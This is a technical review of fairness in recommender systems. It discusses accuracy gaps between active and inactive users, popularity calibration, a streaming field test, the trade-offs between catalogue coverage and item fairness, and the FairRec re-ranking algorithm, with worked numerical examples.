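Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, compared recommendation accuracy between the 5% of users with the most interactions, whom they labelled "advantaged", and everyone else, whom they labelled "disadvantaged". They tested four recommendation models on purchases and ratings from Amazon's beauty, grocery and health categories. Each model had to rank each user's hidden purchases among 100 random items that the user had never bought or rated.

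Active users got much better results than inactive users with every model. On the grocery data, a neural-network model had an nDCG of 68.3% for active users and 36.1% for inactive users. Its F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of hidden purchases found, were 36.0% and 12.5%.

Much of the F1 gap may come from the measure itself. If a user has one hidden purchase, at least nine of ten recommendations are misses, so the highest possible F1 is 18.2%. With five hidden purchases, the maximum is 66.7%. Active users have more purchases to hide, so their maximum tends to be higher. nDCG adjusts for this by comparing each list with the best possible one. A large gap remains under nDCG, so the difference is probably not just an artefact of F1.

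Dividing users by spending gave similar results. When Li and colleagues instead divided them by the most expensive item each had bought, the grocery gap in nDCG fell from 32.2 points to 13.4.

They also tried to narrow the gap with a re-ranking method that maximizes the total predicted score while limiting the difference in average F1 between the two groups. On the grocery data, inactive users' nDCG rose from 36.1% to 39.2%, but active users' fell from 68.3% to 50.0%. Because there were far more inactive users, the overall average rose from 38.9% to 40.1%.

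A live platform might not achieve the same gain, because F1 depends on what each user later buys, and the description of the method does not explain how the re-ranker could estimate this beforehand. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) repeated the study and found that the results also depended on the type of product, the underlying model and the definition of the advantaged group.

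On MovieLens, niche users were the most active, yet their recommendations matched their histories least closely in popularity. On Amazon, the most active users got the most accurate recommendations. Both findings could be true of the same people, since a system with plenty of data on someone can predict many of their choices and still recommend too many popular items. A platform that protects "disadvantaged" users could therefore protect quite different people depending on how it measures disadvantage.

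### When a recorded loss is a gain

If predicted scores are too high for popular items, they can hide a benefit to niche users. One possible reason for such overestimates is that high ratings cluster on popular items. Mansoury and colleagues observed this clustering in all four data sets of their 2026 study, which covered books, films, restaurants and local businesses.

To test how high ratings of popular items affect recommendations, Mansoury and colleagues changed the highest ratings of the most popular items to the lowest possible rating. They did this for the top 1% of items, then for larger groups up to the top 50%, without changing how many ratings any item had. As the group grew, coverage rose and exposure became more even, but measured accuracy fell. They note that popularity bias in the test itself may explain part of that fall.

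Turning a 5 into a 1 is a drastic change, so some loss of accuracy is to be expected. The study's milder correction, which trains models on percentiles, sometimes reduced accuracy very little. With one matrix-factorization method on the local-business data, it raised coverage by 16.8% and lowered nDCG by 1.2%. The study did not examine which users gained or lost.

High ratings for popular films may also reflect real quality, but a film that most viewers love can still be a poor choice for someone with unusual tastes. Suppose the system predicts that a niche user will rate a hit 4.4 and an obscure documentary 4.0, but the user would actually rate them 3.5 and 4.5. Replacing the hit with the documentary lowers the list's predicted total by 0.4 points and raises the user's real enjoyment by 1.0. The satisfaction ratio falls because it uses predicted scores.

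Recommending an unpopular documentary only works if it suits the user. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* gives the example of a documentary and an equally unpopular film noir, where someone may enjoy one and dislike the other. Random obscure films would often be poor choices even for niche users, who like some little-known films but not all of them.

### Calibrated popularity

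The same 2021 study proposed a re-ranking method, calibrated popularity, that gives each user roughly the mix of popular and obscure items in their history. It sorts items into three groups: head, middle and tail. If a user's history is 30% head, 20% middle and 50% tail, the method aims for similar shares in the list. From 100 candidates, it looks for the ten that maximize:

(1 − λ) × (sum of predicted scores) − λ × J(P, Q)

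P is the mix in the user's history, weighted by ratings, and Q is the mix in the list. J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average:

J(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the mixes match and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have nothing in common. A list with 70% head, 30% middle and no tail items would have a divergence of 0.32 from the history above. The study's User Popularity Deviation averages this value over the users in each group, then across groups.

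The researchers compared calibrated popularity with other methods, including Antikacioglu and Ravi's flow method, which aims for coverage. They chose settings that gave fairly similar precision.

| Data and method | Precision | Coverage | Popularity deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, original lists | 0.327 | 19.4% | 0.368 |
| MovieLens, flow method | 0.300 | 51.9% | 0.302 |
| MovieLens, calibrated popularity | 0.289 | 28.1% | 0.152 |
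| Last.fm, original lists | 0.076 | 13.7% | 0.466 |
| Last.fm, flow method | 0.077 | 17.5% | 0.453 |
| Last.fm, calibrated popularity | 0.071 | 20.3% | 0.246 |

Re-ranking only for coverage brought the lists slightly closer to users' usual mix. Calibration brought them much closer, and on the music data it also covered more of the catalogue than the flow method. All three user groups had their lowest deviation with calibrated popularity, and the differences between the groups were small.

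The method directly minimizes the same divergence that the deviation measures, so the low deviation is not independent evidence that users were happier. Precision fell on both data sets, although this test favours popular items. The study reports precision only for all users combined, so it doesn't show whether niche users got more films they liked.

Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, identify two further problems with User Popularity Deviation. It can give the same score to a list that is too popular and one that is too obscure, and it ignores differences within each of the three groups. They instead compare the popularity distributions of the user's history and the recommended list at several points. For example, they check what share of the user's history is less popular than the list's median item by popularity. If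 the share is 80% instead of 50%, the list is too popular for that user.

They also found that ordinary lists do not always contain too many popular items. They tested SASRec, a model that predicts a user's next choice from the order of past ones. On two MovieLens data sets and a set of beer ratings, its recommendations tended to be less popular than the items in users' histories. On data about visits to places in Tokyo, the popularity of the two already matched well. Methods that pushed everyone towards obscure items made the mismatch worse.

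Schirmer and colleagues therefore estimate the mismatch separately for each user. Their method, SPREE, adjusts the model's internal calculations to make a user's recommendations more or less popular as needed, without retraining it. SPREE gave a better trade-off between accuracy and popularity match than the other methods they tested. With a model like SASRec, a re-ranker that adds rare items to every list could move many users' recommendations further from their usual tastes.

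### A field test in Norway

In *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023), Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues tested calibrated popularity on the film section of TV 2 Play, a Norwegian streaming service. They divided its users into two groups of more than 10,000 people each. One group kept the service's ordinary recommendations, and the other got re-ranked ones.

Short trials showed that two common research settings didn't work well. When the method re-ranked ten films, many users never scrolled far enough to see the changes, so the researchers re-ranked only the first five. When they counted the top 20% of films as popular, the method classed most users as fans of popular films and changed the lists of fewer than 30%.

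The main test ran in three phases between December 2022 and March 2023. The first phase counted the top 5% of films as popular, and the second counted the top 2.5%. In the third, the method inserted random less-popular films regardless of their predicted relevance. The click-through rate measured how often users clicked on something in the recommendation row.

| Phase | Ordinary lists | Re-ranked lists | Relative change | p-value |
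|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, top 5% | 24.87 | 25.18 | +1.25% | 0.06 |
| Calibrated, top 2.5% | 18.91 | 18.12 | −4.18% | 0.05 |
| Random less-popular films | 22.59 | 23.10 | +2.25% | 0.02 |

The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which detect a change in only one direction. Since clicks could have risen or fallen, a two-tailed test seems more suitable. It would roughly double the p-values, leaving only the one for the increase from random films below the usual 0.05 threshold.

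That increase casts some doubt on the idea that obscure films have to match a user's tastes. The researchers suggest people may have clicked out of curiosity about films they hadn't seen. A month of extra clicks doesn't show that users enjoyed those films or would keep clicking once the novelty wore off.

In their survey of the field, Klimashevskaia and colleagues write that the test showed no harm to recommendation quality, as measured by clicks. This fits the first phase better than the second, where clicks fell by about 4%. The test was, however, much larger than the user studies in the survey, most of which recruited only a few dozen people.

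Calibration did not widen the range of films recommended. In the first phase, the group with re-ranked lists saw 2,682 different films in its recommendations, compared with 3,038 for the group with ordinary lists. Yet users with re-ranked lists watched more different films, 2,884 against 2,545. The researchers think these users may have found something new sooner and scrolled less. But the group watched more different films than its recommendations included, so some of the viewing must have started elsewhere on the service.

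The results combine all users in each group, so they don't show whether viewers with niche tastes clicked more after calibration or whether fans of popular films clicked less.

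## When broad catalogue coverage and user fairness conflict

A re-ranking method may concentrate losses on a few users because it places items carelessly or because no other placement would give the same coverage. Simple counting, which does not come from a published study, helps tell these cases apart.

### How many slots full coverage needs

To show its whole catalogue, a platform has to give one slot to each item missing from the original lists. It therefore never needs more replacements than there are items in the catalogue, however many slots its users have in total.

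In the 2018 experiment by Leonhardt and colleagues, about 1,665 films were missing from the original lists. Recommending each of them once would fill 35% of the 4,715 slots. If every film suited every user, these replacements could be spread evenly, with 722 users losing two of their five original films and 221 losing one. Recommendation Disparity would then be about 0.055 at full coverage. The greedy heuristic produced a disparity of 0.201 at 60.5% coverage.

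Adomavicius and Kwon's MovieLens dataset had more users (2,830) than films (1,919), so on the same assumption, no user would have to give up more than one slot.

Losses are spread differently when the catalogue is very large. If 1,000 users have five slots each and the catalogue has 100,000 items, the lists can show at most 5,000 items, or 5% of the catalogue. Reaching that limit means never showing an item twice, so if everyone started with the same few popular items, almost everyone would lose their whole list. Users would lose many of their original recommendations, but the number lost would be nearly the same for each user.

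### A limit on each user's replacements

The maximum-flow model already leaves out items that don't suit a user. It will also replace only a limited number of items in any one list if the network includes only the missing items and the capacity from the source to each user is q instead of N.

If the maximum flow equals the number of missing items, the platform can show all of them without replacing more than q items in anyone's list. It must also avoid dropping the last copy of an item it already shows. It can do this by assigning each such item to a user who keeps it, and lowering that user's capacity if fewer than q slots remain free.

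Suppose Gita, Hugo, Iris and Jonas all have the same four hits in their lists, which leave out films P, Q, R and S. The table shows which of those films suit each person in two cases.

| | Varied tastes | One specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | P, Q, R, S | P, Q, R, S |
| Hugo | P, Q | P |
| Iris | Q, R | P |
| Jonas | P | P |

When users' tastes vary, replacements can be limited to one per user. Jonas gets P, Hugo gets Q, Iris gets R and Gita gets S. A program that filled Gita's list first would reach the same coverage, but its processing order would needlessly concentrate the replacements on her, changing every item on her list.

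With one specialist, only Gita has a suitable score for Q, R and S, perhaps because the three films are in Hungarian and only she speaks it. A limit of one replacement allows only two of the four films to appear. Showing all four requires replacing at least three of Gita's recommendations, so the coverage target itself forces the replacements to be concentrated on her.

In general, a limit of q works if and only if every group of missing items has at least 1/q as many suitable users as items. If three films have only one suitable user among them, for example, a limit of 1 or 2 fails, but a limit of 3 works. The condition follows from a theorem Philip Hall proved in 1935.

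The condition depends on how many users suit each missing item, not on how many items suit each user. Adomavicius and Kwon's users typically had 500 to 800 films with predicted scores above 3.5. If those had been the same 800 films for everyone, the other 1,100 or so would have had no suitable user. With every prediction model, their matching method placed more than 1,400 films, so most films had at least one suitable user. It is unknown how many had only one. Running the network with q set to 1, 2 and 3 would show how low the limit could go.

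Users who receive equal numbers of replacements can still lose different amounts. In the specialist case, the platform could lower its floor until Q and R counted as suitable for Hugo and Iris. Suppose Hugo and Iris would then each lose 1.5 points from receiving one Hungarian film, while Gita would lose 0.2 points for each one she received. If each user gets one of the three films, the total loss is 3.2 points, compared with 0.6 if Gita gets all three. Gita would lose 0.4 points less, but Hugo and Iris would each get a film they probably can't follow.

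### From coverage to item fairness

Published theory mostly studies item fairness, which requires that each item get a fair amount of exposure or utility. This is a stronger requirement than coverage. Dividing the 4,715 slots of the 2018 experiment equally would give each film about 2.8 slots. The 17 original films would together keep about 48 slots, so 99% of the slots would change, compared with 35% for full coverage. Results about item fairness therefore can't be applied to coverage without adjustment.

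Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, analyse what item fairness costs the worst-off user. In their model, the platform shows each user one item, drawn at random with probabilities that the platform chooses. Write ρ(i, j) for the probability that user i gets item j, and w(i, j) for the utility of that match, such as the chance of a click. The user and the item both receive this utility, which the model then normalizes:

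- user i's utility = (sum of ρ(i, j) × w(i, j) over items) / (w(i, j) for the user's favourite item)
- item j's utility = (sum of ρ(i, j) × w(i, j) over users) / (sum of w(i, j) over users)

A user's utility is 1 if they are always shown their favourite item, much like a satisfaction ratio for a list of one. An item's utility is 1 if every user is shown it. Because utilities are normalized this way, the platform doesn't have to show an item to everyone just because nobody likes it much.

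The platform first calculates the highest utility it could guarantee to the worst-off item. It then makes the worst-off user as well off as possible while guaranteeing every item at least a share γ of that maximum. Item fairness becomes stricter as γ rises from 0, where there is no constraint and every user gets their favourite, to 1, where every item is guaranteed the full maximum.

The price of fairness is the relative fall in the worst-off user's utility when γ goes from 0 to 1. Since that utility starts at 1, the price of fairness equals 1 minus the worst-off user's utility under the strictest constraint.

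### Opposed tastes and shared tastes

Greenwood and colleagues use two items to illustrate how much utility users can lose to item fairness. Suppose each user gets a utility of 0.9 from one item and 0.1 from the other. If half the users prefer each item, the platform can give everyone their favourite and both items do as well as possible, so item fairness doesn't reduce user utility.

If everyone prefers the same item, the fairest policy shows each item half the time. A user's expected utility is then (0.45 + 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.556, so the price of fairness is 0.444.

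Theorem 3 in the paper covers the cases in between, for any number of items. It assumes two types of user who rank the items in exactly opposite orders, and proves that the price falls as the split between the types approaches half and half. Applying the formulas from the proof to the two-item example gives these values:

| Share of users who prefer the less popular item | Utility of users who prefer it | Utility of the other users | Price of fairness |
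|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.709 | 0.291 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.843 | 0.157 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.939 | 0.061 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The proof starts from the fact that the strictest item fairness gives every item the same normalized utility. If one item had more than the others, the platform could move some of its exposure to the worst-off items and raise the minimum. The proof then orders the items from one user type's favourite to the other's. In the best solution, each type gets items from its own end of the order, and the two types share at most one item, at the point where their ranges meet. That point is in the middle when the types are equally large. As one type shrinks, the point moves towards that type's favourites, and the larger type gets more items it dislikes.

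The loss therefore falls on the majority, because in the table the minority always gets its favourite, which is also the item that needs more exposure. Fairness to unpopular items need not hurt people with unusual tastes, provided the platform knows those tastes.

Coverage requires much less variety in users' tastes than item fairness does. In every row except the first, showing each user's favourite already covers both items, because each item needs only one user who prefers it. Even in the first row, a platform with 100 users could reach full coverage by showing the unpopular item to one of them. That person's utility would fall by 89%, but the average would fall by only 0.9%. If the platform chose that user at random each time, everyone's expected loss would be 0.9%. When users share tastes, equal exposure lowers everyone's utility, whereas the main problem with coverage is deciding which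 user takes the loss.

Greenwood and colleagues also advise platforms to apply item fairness to the whole population instead of separately to groups with similar tastes. The same advice suits coverage, because requiring the system to recommend every item in the catalogue to at least one horror fan, and again to at least one fan of romantic comedies, would force many poor matches that a single target for everyone would avoid.

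### Users whose tastes the platform has to guess

Theorem 4 in the paper concerns new users, about whom the platform knows little. Two known types of user, again with opposite tastes, each make up a share β of the population, and the remaining 1 − 2β are new. (The main text gives the new users' share as 1 − β, but the proof uses 1 − 2β, which makes the shares add up.) The new users are a mixture of the same two types, but the platform can't tell which type each one is, so it gives each new user the average of the two types' scores.

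The price of misestimation is the relative fall in the worst-off user's true utility when the platform uses these guesses instead of users' real tastes. The theorem assumes n items and β above 1/n. Without item fairness, the platform can keep this loss to at most one half, but with the strictest item fairness the loss can come arbitrarily close to 1, so new users may get almost nothing.

For example, suppose a platform has three films, A, B and C. Fans of A get a utility of 1 from A, 0.02 from B and 0.01 from C. Fans of C get 1 from C, 0.02 from B and 0.01 from A. Known fans of A and known fans of C each make up 40% of users, and the other 20% are new. The platform estimates that a new user would get 0.505 from A, 0.02 from B and 0.505 from C.

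| | New users' true utility | Worst-off user's utility if the platform knew all tastes | Price of misestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No item fairness | 0.505 | 1 | 0.495 |
| Strictest item fairness | 0.02 | 0.512 | 0.961 |

Without item fairness, the recommender shows each new user A or C at random and is right half the time. Under the strictest item-fairness constraint, it must show film B to about half of all users. Showing A to a known fan gives A a utility of 1, while showing it to a new user gives it only an estimated 0.505. Film B gets 0.02 whoever sees it. To serve all three films with the least loss of utility, the recommender keeps A and C for their known fans and shows every new user B, which none of them wants. Maximizing the worst-off user's utility doesn't help, because the item constraint leaves no better option.

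The same thing can happen when a platform re-ranks for coverage. If B were missing from all lists, a method that minimizes predicted loss would give it to a new user, at an estimated loss of 0.485, instead of a known fan, at a loss of 0.98. That estimate is correct on average, because a guess is less valuable than a known favourite, but the loss falls on someone who was already getting worse recommendations. Far fewer users are affected than under item fairness, because B needs only one viewer. If a platform had 10,000 new users and 500 missing items, coverage would affect at most 5% of the new users.

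### A test on research papers

Greenwood and colleagues tested both theorems by building a recommender for arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. The items were 14,307 computer science papers from 2020, and the users were 20,512 authors who had also posted papers earlier. The recommender estimated an author's interest in a new paper by comparing the words in its abstract with those in each of the author's older abstracts and taking the closest match. Words that were rare elsewhere counted for more.

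These similarity scores partly reflected real interest. In a check on 1,128 authors, they averaged 0.124 for papers the author later cited and 0.041 for papers the author didn't. Without item fairness, an average of more than 47% of papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of reaching any user, even with as many users as papers.

For the main test, the researchers drew ten samples of 200 papers and 500 authors, calculated the worst-off author's utility at 50 levels of γ in each, and averaged the results. Up to about 90% of maximal item fairness, the worst-off author lost fairly little utility, but beyond that the loss rose steeply. The paper defines the price of fairness at γ = 1, so that measure reflects only the loss at maximal item fairness, where it is greatest.

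To test whether item fairness harms authors more when their tastes are similar, the researchers sorted the authors into 41 clusters and drew each sample from a single cluster. Item fairness did harm these more uniform groups more, as Theorem 3 predicts.

In most of these tests, an item gained more from an interested reader, but coverage ignores interest. Rampisela calls item fairness measures that leave out relevance in this way "exposure-based". Greenwood and colleagues also tested an exposure-based version on smaller samples of 20 papers and 40 authors, and varied tastes again made the trade-off milder.

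In a sample of that size, equal exposure means two readers per paper, so one reader per paper corresponds to γ = 0.5. If users there also lose little until the constraint is very strict, they would lose little under full coverage. But the platform would have to coordinate its random draws, because drawing a paper for each author independently could leave more than a third of the papers with no readers, even at an average of one reader per paper.

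The test of misestimation had less alarming results than Theorem 4. The researchers treated 10% of the authors in each sample as new and gave them the average scores of the other 90%. The worst-off author then did badly even without item fairness, and stricter item fairness did not increase the loss from misestimation on average. Near γ = 1 the loss shrank, because item fairness reduced the utility the worst-off author could have had if the platform had known everyone's tastes. New users' utility stayed low.

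The result also depends on how one measures user fairness. Using the utility of the three worst-off users, or the sum of the logarithms of everyone's utility, instead of the utility of the single worst-off user did seem to raise the price of misestimation at the strictest levels of item fairness.

Similarity between abstracts is a rough substitute for what a reader gains from a paper, and the theorems cover only two or three types of user. Greenwood and colleagues also point out that no real platform would sacrifice everyone else's recommendations to help the worst-off user or item. They mention unpublished work by Jon Kleinberg and Michela Meister on the share of users who suffer a given loss in the worst case. That share bears more directly on whether losses are concentrated than the worst-off user's utility does.

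### Longer lists

The model's most important limitation for top-N lists is that it gives each user only one item. *Equity by Design?* (2026) studies longer lists. In its experiments, guaranteeing exposure to producers barely reduced recommendation quality when each user received one item, but this did not hold for lists of several items. Each slot after a user's best match holds a less relevant item, so the loss from redistributing exposure builds up over the list. *Equity by Design?* attributes fairness without this loss to varied preferences rather than to the fairness constraint itself, and leaves a formal proof to later work.

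It also found that helping the average user or the single worst-off user did not protect disadvantaged groups. Narrowing the gaps between groups required optimizing for the whole worst-off portion of users.

For coverage, longer lists have the opposite effect on the share of slots that must change. Under equal exposure, an item is owed a fixed share of all slots, so the number it must receive grows with the lists. Under coverage it needs one slot, however long the lists are. With 1,000 users and 500 items, the numbers are:

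| Slots per user | Slots in total | Most replacements needed for full coverage | Slots each item gets under equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 (50% of slots) | 2 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 20 |

The large sacrifice that item fairness requires in long lists is therefore no evidence that coverage requires one too. A platform that wants each item to appear many times, as Muter and Aytekin propose, has a goal somewhere between coverage and item fairness.

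### One ranking for users who want different things

Varied tastes help only if the platform can tell users apart. Wang and Joachims (2020), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, consider a service that knows the mix of interests among its visitors but not what each visitor wants, so it draws everyone's ranking from the same probability distribution. Their measure of user fairness gives more credit for raising the utility of a user group that has little. Item fairness requires each group of items to get exposure in proportion to its average relevance.

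A ranking can be fair to items and useless to a whole group of users. Suppose 60% of visitors want thrillers, 40% want romances, and people look only at the top three positions. Two studios each offer three equally good thrillers and three equally good romances. Thrillers are more relevant on average, so a service that divides exposure fairly between the studios, and otherwise maximizes average utility, fills all three positions with thrillers from both. This is fair to the studios, but romance fans see nothing they want. If the service knew who wanted romances, it could show them romances from both studios and avoid the conflict.

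The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Wang and Joachims also measured the trade-off in 50,000 trials, each ranking 15 of 100 real films for invented audiences. They grouped the films by whether the lead actor was Black or white, and the users into men and women, whose tastes in genre partly differed.

| What the ranking aims for | Average utility | User fairness (higher is better) | Item unfairness (lower is better) |
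|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 1.518 | 1.447 | 0.186 |
| Item fairness | 1.509 | 1.437 | 0.000 |
| User fairness | 1.498 | 1.476 | 0.193 |
| Both kinds of fairness | 1.489 | 1.466 | 0.000 |

Imposing item fairness alone lowered user fairness by only 0.7%. The last row shows the results for TSFD Rank, the paper's own method, which finds the probabilities that are fairest to users among those that are fair to items, then picks varied rankings that match them. It was fairer than the ordinary ranking to both users and items, though average utility was 1.9% lower. The conflict was mild in this test, although it is total in the theorem, and the platform could avoid most of it by including users in the objective.

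As the two groups' tastes diverged, the minority's utility fell relative to the majority's, even when the ranking was meant to be fair to users. Greenwood and colleagues found the opposite because their platform gives different users different items. Re-ranking for coverage usually works on personal lists, so it should benefit from varied tastes, except among new users whose lists are all based on the same average.

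### When users choose only one item from a list

The calculations so far count a loss whenever a lower-scored item enters a list. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations*, argue that this misrepresents what users gain. Someone looking for a film tonight will watch one, so the list needs only one film they like.

In their model, a user is in the mood for exactly one type of item, type t with probability p(t), and then likes each item of that type with probability q. If the list has n(t) items of each type, the chance that the user likes at least one is:

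1 − (sum of p(t) × (1 − q)^n(t) over types)

Suppose a viewer wants comedy 80% of the time and action 20% of the time, and q is 0.5. A list of ten films then gives these results:

| Comedies and action films | Expected number of films the viewer likes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 4.0 | 79.9% |
| 8 and 2 | 3.4 | 94.7% |
| 6 and 4 | 2.8 | 97.5% |
| 5 and 5 | 2.5 | 96.9% |

Replacing four comedies with action films lowers the expected number of liked films by 30%, and a satisfaction ratio based on these probabilities would fall by the same amount. But the viewer is far more likely to find something to watch. The paper's first theorem is that, as the list grows, the list most likely to give the viewer something to watch approaches equal numbers of each type, however strongly the viewer's moods favour one type. The list with the highest expected number of liked items contains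 only the type the viewer is most likely to want.

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ideal amount of variety depends on how much items vary in value. Under one standard assumption about those values, the best list matches the user's usual mix of genres, as a calibrated list does. If a few items are worth far more than the rest, the best list keeps offering the user's favourite genre, because the next item from it might be one of those few.

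The benefit of variety also depends on how many items people use. In simulations with two types of item, preferred 70% and 30% of the time, the best list of ten had six items of the favourite type if the user consumed up to two. If the user could consume five, all ten were of the favourite type. Goodreads data from 206 readers supported this. A varied list of books had a lower average match than the most accurate list, but its best book was a better match.

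This research concerns individual diversity, the variety within one user's list, and an item added for catalogue coverage may not increase it. The item could be one more comedy, or a film the viewer would never watch. Even then, in the model, a single replacement in a long list seems to do little harm. If a film the viewer would never watch replaces one of the ten comedies, the chance of finding something to watch falls only from 79.92% to 79.84%. In a list of two comedies, the same replacement lowers it from 60% to 40%.

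The model assumes that the comedies are equally promising, so it understates the damage from losing a favourite from the top of the list. It also gives a reason to care about who bears the losses, even for readers who don't value equality for its own sake. Spreading ten useless films over ten such viewers reduces the expected number who find something to watch by 0.008. Giving all ten to one viewer reduces it by 0.8, about a hundred times as much.

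## Re-ranking methods that limit each user's loss

A platform can build a rule about users' losses into the re-ranking instead of measuring them afterwards. The capped flow model limits how many items each user gives up. Most published methods use other rules, such as limiting how much any user would prefer someone else's list or giving extra weight to users whose lists are poor.

### FairRec

Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, treat re-ranking as a problem of dividing copies of items among users. Their method aims to give every item a minimum number of appearances. If m users have N slots each and the catalogue has n items, an equal division gives each item mN/n slots. Rounded down, this is the maximin share, the highest minimum that a platform can promise to every item. A platform can also promise just a fraction α of it. The number of promised appearances is then:

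ℓ = α × m × N / n, rounded down

For users, Patro and colleagues start from envy-freeness, which means that nobody would get a higher total predicted score from another user's list than from their own. This is sometimes impossible. If two people have to divide one item, whoever goes without will envy the other. FairRec therefore aims for envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), which allows envy only if it would disappear once the other list lost a single item. Write A(u) for user u's list and V_u for the total of u's predicted scores. For every pair of users u and w, EF1 requires:

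V_u(A(u)) ≥ V_u(A(w)) − (u's highest score for any item in A(w))

The algorithm has two phases:

1. Make ℓ copies of each item and put the users in any order.
2. Let the users take turns. On each turn, the user gets the highest-scoring item that still has a copy and is not already in their list.
3. End the first phase when the copies run out or the next user has nothing left to take.
4. In the second phase, lift the limit on copies and fill the empty slots with each user's best remaining items.

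Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, the four users from the first example, have two slots each and choose from five films. With α at 1, ℓ is 8/5 rounded down, so there is one copy of each film. Ana takes A, Ben takes B, Chloe takes D and Dev takes C. On her second turn, Ana gets E, the last copy. The other three fill their second slot with A.

| User | First phase | Second phase | Original total | New total |
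|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A (4.8), E (3.1) | – | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Ben | B (4.5) | A (4.7) | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Chloe | D (3.8) | A (4.9) | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Dev | C (3.7) | A (4.6) | 9.1 | 8.3 |

All five films appear, but Ana bears more than half of the total 2.9-point loss, even though she chose first. Another plan would put C in Ana's list, D in Chloe's and E in Ben's, each in place of B. This plan also shows all five films, but the total loss is 1.8 points and nobody loses more than 0.9.

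FairRec's result still satisfies EF1. Ben's list would be worth 9.4 points to Ana, but without film A it would be worth 4.6, less than the 7.9 she gets from her own list.

If ℓ is at least 1, every item appears at least once, so FairRec raises aggregate diversity to its maximum. The first phase can end early if the next user already has every item that still has copies left, so up to N items can appear fewer than ℓ times. If ℓ is 0, the first phase does nothing and all users keep their original lists.

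### What EF1 allows

EF1 is a weak condition for short lists. Removing the item a user likes most from another user's list leaves N − 1 items, which are worth no more to the first user than the second to Nth items in their own top-N list. Those items make up at most (N − 1)/N of the top-N list's total value. EF1 therefore always holds for a user with a satisfaction ratio of at least (N − 1)/N, whatever other people receive.

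For lists of five, the threshold is 0.8, so one user could lose a fifth of their total predicted score while everyone else lost nothing. The hardest-hit users in the 2018 experiment lost about that much, by the rough estimate made earlier. For lists of 20, the threshold is stricter, at 0.95.

The algorithm can also break EF1 when there are two or more copies of each item, although both FairRec papers include a proof that it can't. The following counterexample is in neither paper. Three users have four slots each and choose from six films, so with α at 1 there are two copies of each film. Wes and Zoe rank the films alphabetically. Uma gives C a score of 5, A and B a score of 4, and the others a score of 1.

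| Round | Wes | Zoe | Uma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | C |
| 2 | B | B | D |
| 3 | C | D | E |
| 4 | E | F | F |

Uma's list is worth 8 points to her, and Wes's list would be worth 14 to her. Even without film C, Wes's list would be worth 9 to her, so EF1 fails. The proof assumes that whatever Wes takes in one round was available to Uma in the round before. But Uma already had film C and couldn't take the second copy, so it was still there for Wes in round 3.

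This can't happen with one copy of each item, since nobody else can take an item that Uma already has. A platform that only wants full coverage can set ℓ to 1 and keep the guarantee.

### FairRec's results

Patro and colleagues tested FairRec on two data sets. One came from Google Local, Google's service for finding nearby businesses, and had 11,172 customers and 855 businesses in and around Manhattan. The other had 1,892 Last.fm users and 17,632 artists. They scored the businesses in two ways, by matrix factorization and by dividing each business's average rating by its distance from the customer.

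In ordinary lists of 20, the least-shown half of the businesses got 5% of the exposure under matrix factorization and 32% under the distance formula. On Last.fm, the least-shown half of the artists got 11%.

Biswas, Patro and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms*, extended the tests to seven baselines. Their measure of user utility is the same as the satisfaction ratio, so ordinary top-N lists have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0 by definition. The other methods compared as follows:

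- Random lists, and lists of whichever items had appeared least, lowered mean utility the most. With longer lists, they also spread the losses very unevenly.
- Lists that were half ordinary and half random, or half ordinary and half least-shown items, had moderate losses.
- Two earlier re-ranking methods, one with a score bonus for under-exposed items and the other with minimum-exposure constraints, had larger losses than FairRec and more disparity between users.
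- FairRec stayed close to the ordinary lists in mean utility. As α rose, the mean fell slightly and the standard deviation rose slightly.

Most of these results appear only as plots, but Biswas and colleagues give exact figures for the distance-based scores with lists of 20 and α at 0.5. In that setting, FairRec had a mean utility of 0.9834 and a standard deviation of 0.0167. The Gini coefficient of any set of values is at most the standard deviation divided by the product of √3 and the mean, so FairRec's Score Disparity was at most 0.0098, compared with 0.036 for the greedy heuristic in the 2018 experiment.

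The comparison favors FairRec because the Google test was much easier. It had 261 slots per business, and exposure under the distance formula was already fairly even. The MovieLens test had fewer than three slots per film and started from 17 films. Still, the Google result shows that a method can guarantee full coverage while keeping users' relative losses small and similar.

Last.fm was harder. With fewer than ten slots per user, there are more artists than total slots, so no method can show them all. With 20 slots per user, the maximin share is only 2, and ℓ rounds down to 0 for any α below about 0.47, which leaves the ordinary lists unchanged.

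Biswas and colleagues also tested a variant, FairRecPlus, that looks for cycles of envy during the first phase. If Ana prefers Ben's partial list, Ben prefers Chloe's and Chloe prefers Ana's, each takes the list they prefer. In the same Google test, this raised mean utility only from 0.9834 to 0.9841, and the standard deviation rose from 0.0167 to 0.0169. In the worst case, the extra computation grows with the fourth power of the number of users.

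### Whether envy is the right test

Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Envy-Free but Still Unfair*, object to judging personalized lists by envy at all. They imagine 99 users who like only blue items and one who likes only red items. If everyone gets the same five blue items, nobody envies anyone, but the user who likes red gets nothing of value. Replacing one blue item with a red one in every list would narrow the gap between the two kinds of user, but envy would stay at zero.

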